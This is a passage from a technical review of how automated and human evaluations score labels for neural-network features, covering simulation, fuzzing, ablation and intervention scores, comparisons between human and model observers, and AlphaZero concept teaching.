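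For a cleaner test, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random position, and added random passages. The best fixed position for all 49 features scored 0.015. Jev still scored 0.331, against 0.013 with shuffled labels, and 0.285 of that came from the within-passage term. This is good evidence that Jev used the labels to find the right tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, with OpenAI's original simulation method, scored 0.194, against 0.019 with shuffled labels.

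Jev had averaged 0.478 on the cropped passages, and it scored higher on them than on the clean passages for 44 of 49 features. The two sets also differed in length and in their share of random passages, so the crop may not explain the whole drop. The features ranked fairly similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.73), and Chen could not show that the shortcut had changed the rankings. These scores may therefore be less misleading for comparing features than for judging how good a label is.

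### Deliberately damaged labels

The scoring formula also needs testing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* makes a correct label less accurate and checks whether the score drops. Its example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union is the number of pictures where the label applies and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

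| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score, and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat". Only intersection over union singles out "pet".

The paper turns this into two tests. The missing-labels test makes a label too narrow by randomly removing about half of the inputs it covers. The extra-labels test makes it too broad by adding random inputs until it covers about twice as many. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of neurons in both tests. Five of the 18 scores passed clearly: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve.

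Balanced accuracy and AUROC, which EleutherAI uses, failed the extra-labels test. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a label covers all of these and equally many others. The label's false-alarm rate is $p/(1-p)$, so its balanced accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

Consider a feature that fires on one input in 10,000, with a label that covers all of those inputs and an equal number on which the feature doesn't fire. The label's balanced accuracy is 0.99995, but its F1 is 0.67.

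Pearson correlation passed only when the inputs were a random sample. With OpenAI's mix of top and random passages, it detected the extra labels for only about 60 percent of neurons. The researchers also measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones for neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation on random samples did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on the top-and-random mix reached only 0.66.

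### When the observer already knows the task

Tests of a whole model's output need a baseline for what the observer knows beforehand. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 predict how likely two small language models were to answer yes to questions about topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring. They chose questions with no objectively correct answer so that knowing the subject would not be enough. GPT-4 could read explanations of the model's answers to other questions, but not of the answer it was predicting, since that could give the answer away. On average across topics, GPT-4 predicted no better with any explanation method than without explanations. Simple statistical methods were usually worse than GPT-4, but for one model's answers about harmful requests, a logistic regression had a prediction error of 0.08, against 0.11 for GPT-4 without explanations.

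Poché and colleagues used classification tasks, such as identifying someone's profession from a short biography. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. To exceed 0.7 without explanations (see Section 1), a simulator had to predict at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors, even if it predicted every correct answer. Many of these errors are probably borderline cases that another model would also get wrong.

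Explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another used "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods led to the same average score, 0.712. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where general knowledge is less useful. Telling the simulator to copy the classifier even when it disagreed with the classifier generally lowered the score.

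If codes such as "Class_0" replace the class names, a simulator that sees no examples or explanations can only guess. But as Section 1 described, explanations can then raise the score by revealing which class each code stands for. Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve this, because a word like "scalpel" reveals the same information.

These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Explanations helped three of the four slightly but did not help Llama 3.1 8B. A more capable simulator might make better use of explanations, but it would probably also be better at the tasks themselves, so its scores would still have to be compared with the same baseline.

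### A protocol for a careful test

A tester could combine these controls in the following order:

1. Cut passages so that the strongest activation falls at a random position. If the SAE's training text began with a special opening marker, include it when computing activations. When Chen left it out, the first token received 84 percent of a typical feature's activation.
2. Keep the test passages separate from those used to write the label, and draw the two sets with different random seeds.
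3. Include activating passages from the whole range, random passages and near misses, and report the results for each group. In fuzzing, copy the marks for non-activating passages from activating ones.
4. Choose the explanation-free rules before seeing any results, and score them on the same items. The list should include always yes, always no, fixed positions, the number of marks and the order of the passages.
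5. Run the simulator with the right label, a random feature's label, a similar feature's label and no label. Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if it beats every explanation-free rule and a shuffled label brings it down to their level or below.
6. Build a word look-up table from separate text and score it too.
7. For a correlation, report the part within passages. For yes-or-no answers, report both error rates, and estimate F1 at the feature's natural frequency.
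8. Repeat the test with several random draws of passages and at least two simulators.
9. Before claiming that the features reflect what the network learned, run the same test on an SAE trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

The rules and the look-up table need no calls to a language model. With the extra labels in step 5, the simulation takes about four times as much computation. Step 9 needs another SAE, and each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' study took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. Someone who only wants labels for finding passages that activate a feature can skip step 9.

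## Can the observer predict what a feature does to the output?

A label can pass every control in the last section and still describe only when a feature fires. An active feature also adds its direction to the network's internal state, which later layers use, so the output may change. Detection, fuzzing and simulation do not test whether an observer can predict these effects.

The inputs that activate a feature and its effects on the output can suggest different concepts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business. Amplifying it steers the model towards the concept of war. An observer who had seen only the sentences would expect more text about business, while one who had seen only the effects would expect the feature to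 fire on reports of battles. An observer with both kinds of evidence could work out that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

### Covering part of a photograph

Researchers can also ask an observer about the effect of a change to the input. Zimmermann and colleagues did this in 2021 with units of GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, placing a grey-ish square of 90 by 90 pixels where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

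People were right 60 percent of the time without reference images and about 67 percent of the time with nine. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 0.20 and 0.34. It hardly mattered whether the reference images were photographs, synthetic images, a mixture, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The two researchers who led the study took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

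Simple rules were nearly as accurate as people. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63 percent of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform region. People could therefore have achieved most of their accuracy without knowing anything about the unit.

This is a poor result for synthetic images in particular, because the experiment directly tested the hope that they isolate what causes a unit to fire. The task was also hard for reasons unrelated to the references. A fixed-size square may not fit the part of the image that matters, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation.

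### Ablation scoring

The more demanding test that OpenAI's researchers tried on GPT-2 XL (see Section 2) is called ablation scoring. They ran the network on a text, replaced one neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, and measured how far the output moved. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's average. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)),\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu),\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

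Here $m(x)$ is the network's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the predicted activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is its average activation. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. If replacing the neuron's activations with their average changes the output by a JSD of 0.010, and replacing them with the predictions changes it by 0.007, the score is 0.3. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions that do worse than the average.

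Unlike a correlation, this score depends on the scale of the predictions, so the experimenter has to rescale them first.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* applies the test to a late layer of ResNet-50, using the change in the classifier's loss (its prediction error) instead of the JSD. Labels from three older methods scored between 0.014 and 0.022. The paper's own labels are weighted sums of concepts, and the best version scored 0.073. One label begins with 2.78 times "snowmobile" plus 2.60 times "ski". The paper also reports that OpenAI's labels mostly scored close to 0 on random text.

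These numbers look dreadful, but they mostly follow from the correlations. If the predictions correlate with the true activations at $\rho$, the best rescaling leaves an error whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the neuron's own. Replacing the neuron with its average leaves an error of the full size. If the loss changes in proportion to the error, the ablation score should be about

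$$1 - \sqrt{1-\rho^2} \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}$$

The best labels had an average correlation of 0.377, which gives an estimated score of 0.074, and the measured score was 0.073. The second-best had an average correlation of 0.292, which gives an estimate of 0.044, and the measured score was 0.043. The estimate is too low for the weaker labels, but it fits the quadratic relationship the paper reports between the two scores. With the JSD, which grows with the square of a small error, the score should be closer to $\rho^2$, so an average correlation of 0.15 would give about 0.02.

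So a low ablation score adds little evidence against a label whose correlation was already low. Ablation scoring is harsher, but the observer still only predicts when the neuron fires. Running the network with the predicted activations shows what they do to the output.

The paper's other experiment is more informative about effects. It measured how removing each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn changed accuracy and loss on each image. For the average neuron, the 100 images that activated it most (0.2 percent of the set) accounted for 1.5 percent of its total impact, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31 percent. The 15 images per neuron that *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* used for its labels would account for 0.26 percent. The total adds up the size of every change, including many tiny ones that may not matter. Still, a label based on a neuron's strongest activations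 leaves out most of the cases in which the neuron affects the output.

### Running a network on predicted activations

Ablation scoring replaces one neuron at a time, but *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) replaced all the features in one layer of Pythia 160M.

They first trained a transcoder on the sixth layer. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to produce the output of one block of the network from that block's input. This one had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on any token. Llama 3 8B then read each feature's label and a passage, and predicted from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature would fire on the last token. The transcoder turned these predictions into an output for the block, which Pythia's remaining layers used to predict the next token. The test used 10,000 passages and required 327 million predictions.

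Using the transcoder with its true activations made Pythia about as bad at predicting text as an earlier checkpoint trained on a quarter of the data. With every feature simulated, Pythia did about as well as a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15 percent. Deleting the block's output gave a similar result, so a simulator that ignored the labels and always predicted zero activation would have done almost as well.

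The reason is that active features are rare, the same problem as in Section 6 but across features instead of passages. On each token, about 32,700 features should be inactive. If the simulator rejects 99 percent of them, it still marks about 327 as active by mistake, ten times as many as should be active. Paulo and Belrose measured a rejection rate of around 80 percent, which means about 6,500 mistakes per token. To make only 32 mistakes, the simulator would have to reject about 99.9 percent of the inactive features.

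They tried to fix this with calibration, changing each feature's predictions so that their distribution matched that of the true activations. If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, only the top thousandth of its predictions stays above zero. This removed most of the false alarms but also set to zero many features that should have been active. Without calibration, Pythia performed about as badly as a barely trained network.

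Replacing only the features with the best detection scores did less damage than replacing a random selection, so detection scores help identify which labels can stand in for a feature. The rewritten network also beat deletion when the researchers calibrated with the real distribution instead of an estimate from a limited sample. They expect a larger sample to give a similar gain, but lacked the resources to check.

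Paulo and Belrose conclude that labels need to be more detailed. That is probably right, but the simulator was also a small model, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the failure came from the simulator and how much from the one-sentence labels. The experiment also sets an extreme standard for labels. A label that is wrong on one passage in five may still help someone studying one feature, but using 32,768 such labels at once overwhelms the network with noise.

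### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL in two ways. In the first test, described in Section 2, the labels reached an average F1 of 0.56, while labels assigned to random neurons scored 0.

A simple classifier trained on the activations of 16 neurons with similar labels reached an F1 of 0.73, but one trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Almost any small group of neurons contains some information about a concept, and finding it there does not show that the network uses it.

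Their second test checked whether the network uses certain neurons to represent the concept. They chose tasks that the network solves perfectly and whose answers depend on the concept. For example, the network continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers also ran it on "The year after 2000 is", recorded the activations of those neurons, and substituted them into the run on 2023. If the neurons carry the year in a form that the network uses, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

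The researchers grouped the labels by concept, because many neurons had nearly the same label. Numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27 percent of the total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they swapped a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose labels had the highest simulation scores. They compared this with swapping random neurons and with swapping the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test inputs.

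Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than the neurons that tracked the concept. In the first layer, the fifth of the neurons that best tracked the concept produced 80 percent of the effect. So the network has neurons that carry these concepts, but the labels were bad at identifying them. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone who used the labels to decide which neurons to edit might as well choose at random.

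The comparison slightly favors the tracking method, which selected neurons using the test inputs themselves. The test is also limited in what it can show about a single label, because the researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer. A neuron that makes the right answer slightly more likely would fail a test that requires the answer to change. Vague labels are a further problem, since a label such as "numerical values" may fit both a first-layer neuron that detects numbers and a middle-layer neuron that compares two of them, and no single task suits both.

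### Intervention scoring

Huang and colleagues started with labels that describe inputs and looked for effects on the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces a score for labels written to describe those effects.

For each feature, EleutherAI's researchers collected 40 passages that activate it and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires. On ten of them, they increased the feature's activation at that token and listed the tokens whose probability rose most. From these lists, Llama 3.1 8B generated a short label, such as "numbers". On the other 30, the model under study generated up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature turned up. The researchers then added a sentence to each text stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, with the label as the ending, and recorded the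 probability that a second copy of Llama assigned to the label.

If $z$ is the label, $i$ a text written with the intervention and $g$ a text written without it, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid i)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

averaged over the prompts. Suppose the label "reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal one. The difference is $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. A label that would fit anything the model writes is equally likely after both texts, so it scores about zero however true it is.

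The size of the push matters a great deal. If the researchers turn almost any feature up far enough, the model will write the same few tokens whatever the prompt, and a label for that is easy to write. They therefore compare features only at equal strength, which they define as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the altered and normal next-token probabilities:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_t p_I(t \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_I(t \mid x)}{p(t \mid x)}\right]$$

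Here $p$ gives the normal probabilities and $p_I$ those under the intervention. If the intervention raises one word's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 and shrinks all the others in proportion, the divergence is about 0.14. If it raises that probability to 0.90, the divergence is about 3.8. The researchers adjusted the strength of the intervention for each feature until the divergence was within 10 percent of the target.

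The two controls were an untrained SAE with 131,072 random directions and the trained features with shuffled labels. Both scored clearly lower than the trained features with their own labels. Trained features scored higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output, while random directions had no describable effect even there. This kind of test might therefore give low scores to the SAEs with frozen random directions in Section 7, whose features can fire in predictable places but should have no recognisable effect on the output.

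One trained feature, in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, makes the model write words related to reputation. It has no simple description in terms of inputs, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. The feature fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next, so to predict its activations from the text, an observer has to repeat much of the computation Gemma did in earlier layers. To describe its effect, the observer only has to notice what the promoted words have in common. The researchers expect this difference in difficulty to grow as models become more capable, since the computation that leads up to a feature may become very hard to follow while its effect stays simple.

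In the same layer, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. Features whose inputs were hard to describe had, on average, effects that were slightly easier to describe. I would not rely on the sign of this correlation, because it was weak and mostly absent in the other layers plotted. In early layers, nearly all intervention scores were low, so they varied too little to show much correlation. The two scores also used different labels, one written from activating passages and the other from effects. The result does rule out using fuzzing as a substitute for a test of effects. A researcher who discards every feature with a low fuzzing score will lose some like the one for reputation.

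### Labels built from outputs

If labels about effects are useful, it would help to have a cheap way of writing them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two. The cheaper one doesn't run the model at all. A language model turns its final internal state into a score for every token by multiplying it with a matrix $W_U$. The researchers feed the feature's direction $v$ through the same step:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

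LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it computes token scores. In one method, GPT-4o mini writes the label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest. In the other, the researchers hold the feature at a high value on 32 random passages and use the tokens whose scores change most.

They compared these labels with labels written from activating passages, using an output test and an input test. In the output test, a judge model reads a label and three sets of text written by the model under study. One set was written with the labelled feature turned up, and the other two with randomly chosen features turned up. The judge has to pick the set that matches the label, so it would be right a third of the time by guessing. In the input test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones. The label passes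 if the feature's average activation is higher on the sentences that fit.

For SAE features of Gemma 2 2B's main internal state, passage-based labels passed the output test 49 percent of the time, while the two kinds of output-based label passed 57 and 55 percent of the time. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 0.24, 0.35 and 0.32. The order reversed on the input test. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, passage-based labels passed the input test 86 percent of the time, against 71 and 74 percent for the output-based labels. Transluce's labels, which its researchers had selected by simulation score, did best at 90 percent.

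Labels that combined the two kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests, but on the output test they scored only about 66 percent for features of the main state and 45 to 50 percent for features taken from the output of a single block. Neither test is very strict. On the output test, the two rival features are random, so the judge often only has to distinguish unrelated topics, such as war and cooking. On the input test, a tiny difference in activation is enough to pass.

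The researchers also compared the labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41 cases, the passage-based and output-based labels were similar. In 23, the output-based label was a broader version of the passage-based one, and in another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together, as with "trade war". The remaining 13 had no clear relation. So for roughly a third of these features, an observer would not have learned what the feature does from an accurate description of when it fires.

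Output-based evidence can sometimes predict inputs as well. The researchers took 1,850 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B that had never fired on the text Neuronpedia used, and built up to 1,600 prompts for each from its output-based labels and tokens. Among features of the main state, 62 percent fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9 percent of those from single blocks. One success in so many attempts is an easy standard to meet. Most of the successful prompts consisted of the marker that opens a text and a single token, so the lists of tokens contributed more than the verbal labels.

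### Effects read from the weights

Multiplying a feature's direction by $W_U$ works only if the feature acts on words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats each SAE feature as two directions. The encoder reads one from the model's state to determine whether the feature fires, and the decoder writes the other into the state when it does. Comparing the reading direction with the model's representations of input tokens shows which words activate the feature, and comparing the writing direction with $W_U$ shows which words it promotes. Neither comparison needs any text or a language model.

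Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens resemble each other in spelling and meaning, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features met this definition in their effect on the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share varied by layer. Almost no early features promoted a coherent group of words, though many responded to one, and by the final layer more than half promoted one. An output-based label for an early Llama feature is therefore likely to be useless, even if the labelling method is good. The exact shares depend on cut-offs that the researchers set by inspection, but the pattern across layers held when they changed the cut-offs.

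They checked the predicted effects by setting a feature to zero on the passage where it fired most strongly and measuring the change in the score of the token it was supposed to promote. They paired each semantic feature with one from the same layer that fired at the same place but was not classified as semantic. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Typical effects were between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for their partners. The effects on ordinary text are probably smaller, because each semantic feature was tested where it fired most strongly.

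Other features act on attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on at each point. A feature can change which earlier tokens the current token attends to, or make later tokens attend more to the current one. Liu and Deng identified such features from the weights and removed them in the same way. The median effect on the attention they were predicted to steer was between 9 and 2,161 times that of comparable features, depending on the layer, the model and the kind of steering.

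A feature of this kind may have no coherent group of words on either side, which leaves an observer unable to say what it makes the model write. The feature can still have a precise function. To test whether an observer understands it, an experimenter would have to ask which earlier token the model will attend to when the feature is active. None of the scores above includes that question.

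## Is a language model a fair stand-in for a human observer?

Most scores for text features come from models acting as observers, but many researchers who use these scores want to know whether people can understand a feature. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and accept a model's judgments only if they correlate strongly with people's. A high correlation means that the model finds the same features easy or hard as people do, but it may still succeed more or less often than they do.

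### Human ratings of labels

EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares its scores with human ratings. Raters compared a label with a passage and chose one of four options, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". They rated 81 labels on 700 passages, with at least five passages per label. The last column is a rough 95 percent range for a sample of 81.

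| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 |

Fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could easily be due to chance, but its lead over surprisal and embedding is probably real. The rating scale may also favour fuzzing, because its top option is about active tokens and fuzzing tests whether the simulator can recognise them.

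The raters gave opinions on how well a label fits a passage and did not predict any activations. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that such opinions are linked to accurate predictions. The 0.69 therefore shows that fuzzing agrees fairly well with people's opinions of a label, but not that it measures how well people could use the label to predict activations.

### People and models on the same task

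Intruder detection allows a more direct comparison, because people and models can look for the same odd passage among five. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features, and their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives ordinary (Pearson) correlations for five models.

| Model | Correlation with the human scores | Correlation with Claude |
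|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, found the intruder only 27 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. Corrected for guessing, its score was 0.09, compared with 0.56 for the human judges. Its scores across features still had a correlation of 0.64 with the judges' scores, so an observer can do little better than guessing and still rank features moderately well.

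The four larger models agree with one another (0.85 to 0.91) more than with the human judges (0.77 to 0.84). They may share habits that people don't have, but the human scores are also noisier. The models judged 100 lists per feature, while the human judges saw only 10 to 20. If the true accuracies of the features have variance $V$, and a score from $n$ lists adds noise with variance $v/n$, then the share of the score's variation that reflects real differences between features is

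$$R_n = \frac{V}{V + v/n}$$

Suppose the true accuracies have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which roughly fits the human results. Then $V$ is 0.0625 and $v$ is about 0.165, so $R_{15}$ is 0.85 and $R_{100}$ is 0.97. A model that matched people perfectly would have an expected correlation of $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.97} \approx 0.91$ with the human scores. Claude's 0.84 is not far below that, and with 56 features its margin of error runs from about 0.74 to 0.90.

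Two people's judgments of 40 features had a correlation of 0.87, and agreement between people is often the natural benchmark for a model. But each person judged only three to five lists per feature. By the same formula, if two equally able people judged four different lists per feature, their expected correlation would be only about 0.6. The two judges therefore probably saw the same lists, so the 0.87 partly reflects agreement about which individual lists are hard. On these features, Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one judge and 0.69 with the other. The judges also designed the test, and two people are too few to establish how much people in general agree.

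### Replacing people with image similarity

The human evidence is much larger for image networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues released the human answers from their study of nine networks as a dataset for developing automatic measures of interpretability. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared these answers with the choices of an image-similarity measure, counting how often it picked the same photograph as people in the two-choice task. The researchers called the measure a good first proxy. It was more accurate for early layers, so they restricted the rest of their analysis to one early layer.

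In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues built a better version on DreamSim, a similarity measure whose developers tuned it to human judgments of which images look alike. For each of the two test photographs $q$, they compute $\Delta(q)$, the average similarity to the strongly activating references minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones, much as example embedding scoring does for passages (see Section 5). If $q_+$ is the photograph that activates the unit and $q_-$ is the other, the predicted probability of a correct choice is

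$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\Delta(q_+) - \Delta(q_-)\right)/\alpha}}$$

A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices. The constant $\alpha$ is the only number fitted to human data, from 5 percent of the units. The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16 and writes it as a multiplier, but $p$ could then never exceed 0.65, and some units average 0.99. The researchers presumably divide by $\alpha$, as in the formula above. For example, if $\Delta(q_+) = 0.2$ and $\Delta(q_-) = -0.1$, $p$ is about 0.87.

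Across the 767 units that people had judged, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80. Only about 30 people answered for each unit, which makes the human data noisy, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only 0.82. They also tested the score on new units, picking the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from each of two networks, and recruited 236 people to judge them. People were most accurate on the units with high scores, less accurate on random units and least accurate on the units with low scores. The correlation on the new units was 0.85, but choosing only units with extreme scores raises a correlation, so this isn't evidence that the score had become more accurate.

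DreamSim predicts human accuracy well, which is the best evidence that an automatic observer can replace people on a particular task. The result also raises doubts about the task, because DreamSim only measures how similar pictures are, without identifying what a unit detects. People may also be matching pictures by resemblance. The DreamSim score uses the weakly activating references too, so it can benefit from the elimination shortcut that Colin and colleagues found in people, and agreement with people would not remove that flaw.

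The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that a human study of this size would cost more than a billion dollars. Networks that classify images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human study of nine networks had found no such relationship, perhaps because it was too small. But people have checked the score on only those nine networks. DreamSim is also built from image networks, so it may rate some networks' units as more coherent than people would.

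Zimmermann and colleagues hope to use the score as a training target, which creates another risk. When they trained a network normally, its average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect that units at that early stage detect simple things such as colours. Training for a high score might therefore favour simple units, or units that score well with DreamSim but not with people. The 0.80 correlation comes from networks that were not trained to score well, so a network trained this way would need a new human test.

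Each new measure also needs its own check against human judgment. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), for example, describes user studies that compare automatic measures of clarity, similarity and multiple meanings with human perception.

### Features that people grasp and a simulator misses

In the intruder test, the human judges mostly found features more interpretable than Claude did. A researcher who uses a model to count the features that score above a fixed threshold will therefore probably undercount the features people could understand.

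A weaker simulator also lowers label scores (see Section 2). When EleutherAI tested the same labels with Llama 3.1 8B instead of the 70B model as the simulator, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the median simulation score fell from 0.29 to 0.26.

One Gemma feature has a label about web addresses that contain query parameters (the part of an address that requests specific data). It scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because in simulation the model had to decide which parts of the address activate the feature. A person who read the label might find this equally hard, or might know the usual structure of such addresses and do better. The simulation score alone doesn't show which is true, but testing a few people with the same label and passages would.

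People can also correct a model's average score by judging a small sample of features. If a model scores 10,000 features and people judge a random 200 of them, the researcher can average the human score minus the model score over the 200 and add the result to the model's average over all 10,000. If human and model scores vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of this difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of the human scores. With the 0.84 from the intruder test, that is 0.32, so people need to judge only about a third as many features to estimate the average as precisely as they would with human scores alone. This corrects only the average, so the model's errors on features outside the sample remain.

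### Features that only a model can predict

The opposite error is calling a feature interpretable because a capable model can predict it, even though no person can. Paulo and Belrose welcome the lower model scores in the intruder test because they suggest that models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people miss. That is reasonable for their 56 features, which came from a network with only 135 million parameters, but their result is little evidence about larger networks or observers more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In Chiaburu and colleagues' survey, a language model already predicted both image features better than the average participant, though the participants did not fail completely.

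Chess is a good place to look for such features because programs play far better than people. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy falls to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to read out.

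Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that have no name and tried to teach them to people. They define a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's internal state, so it is a feature in the sense used so far. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one and searched for the direction that solves

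$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t$$

where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the internal states at step $t$ of the better and worse continuations. The inequality needs some margin in practice, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the total size of the entries, keeps most of them at zero.

The researchers then tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions, with the final version's moves as the answers, and the researchers tested it on others. It improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirements for the student removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.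 A further filter kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts and never saw labels for them. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had about four puzzles per concept.

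| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move on 25 percent of the puzzles before and 47 percent after. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural move that develops a bishop. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens the black king's position, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. On this concept, the player went from none correct out of four to two. Schut and colleagues describe the concept but warn that their description may not capture it fully.

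The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number gains on eight concepts, losses on two and no change on three imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is fairly good evidence of improvement. The cause is less clear, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have prompted the players to look for unusual moves in general. The student network's test included a comparison with random positions to check for this kind of effect, but the grandmasters' test did not.

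The five concepts without a gain are also poor evidence that people cannot understand some concepts. Even if every concept raised a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25 to 47 percent, with only four puzzles in each phase about 38 percent of concepts would show no gain by luck, the same share as the observed five out of 13.

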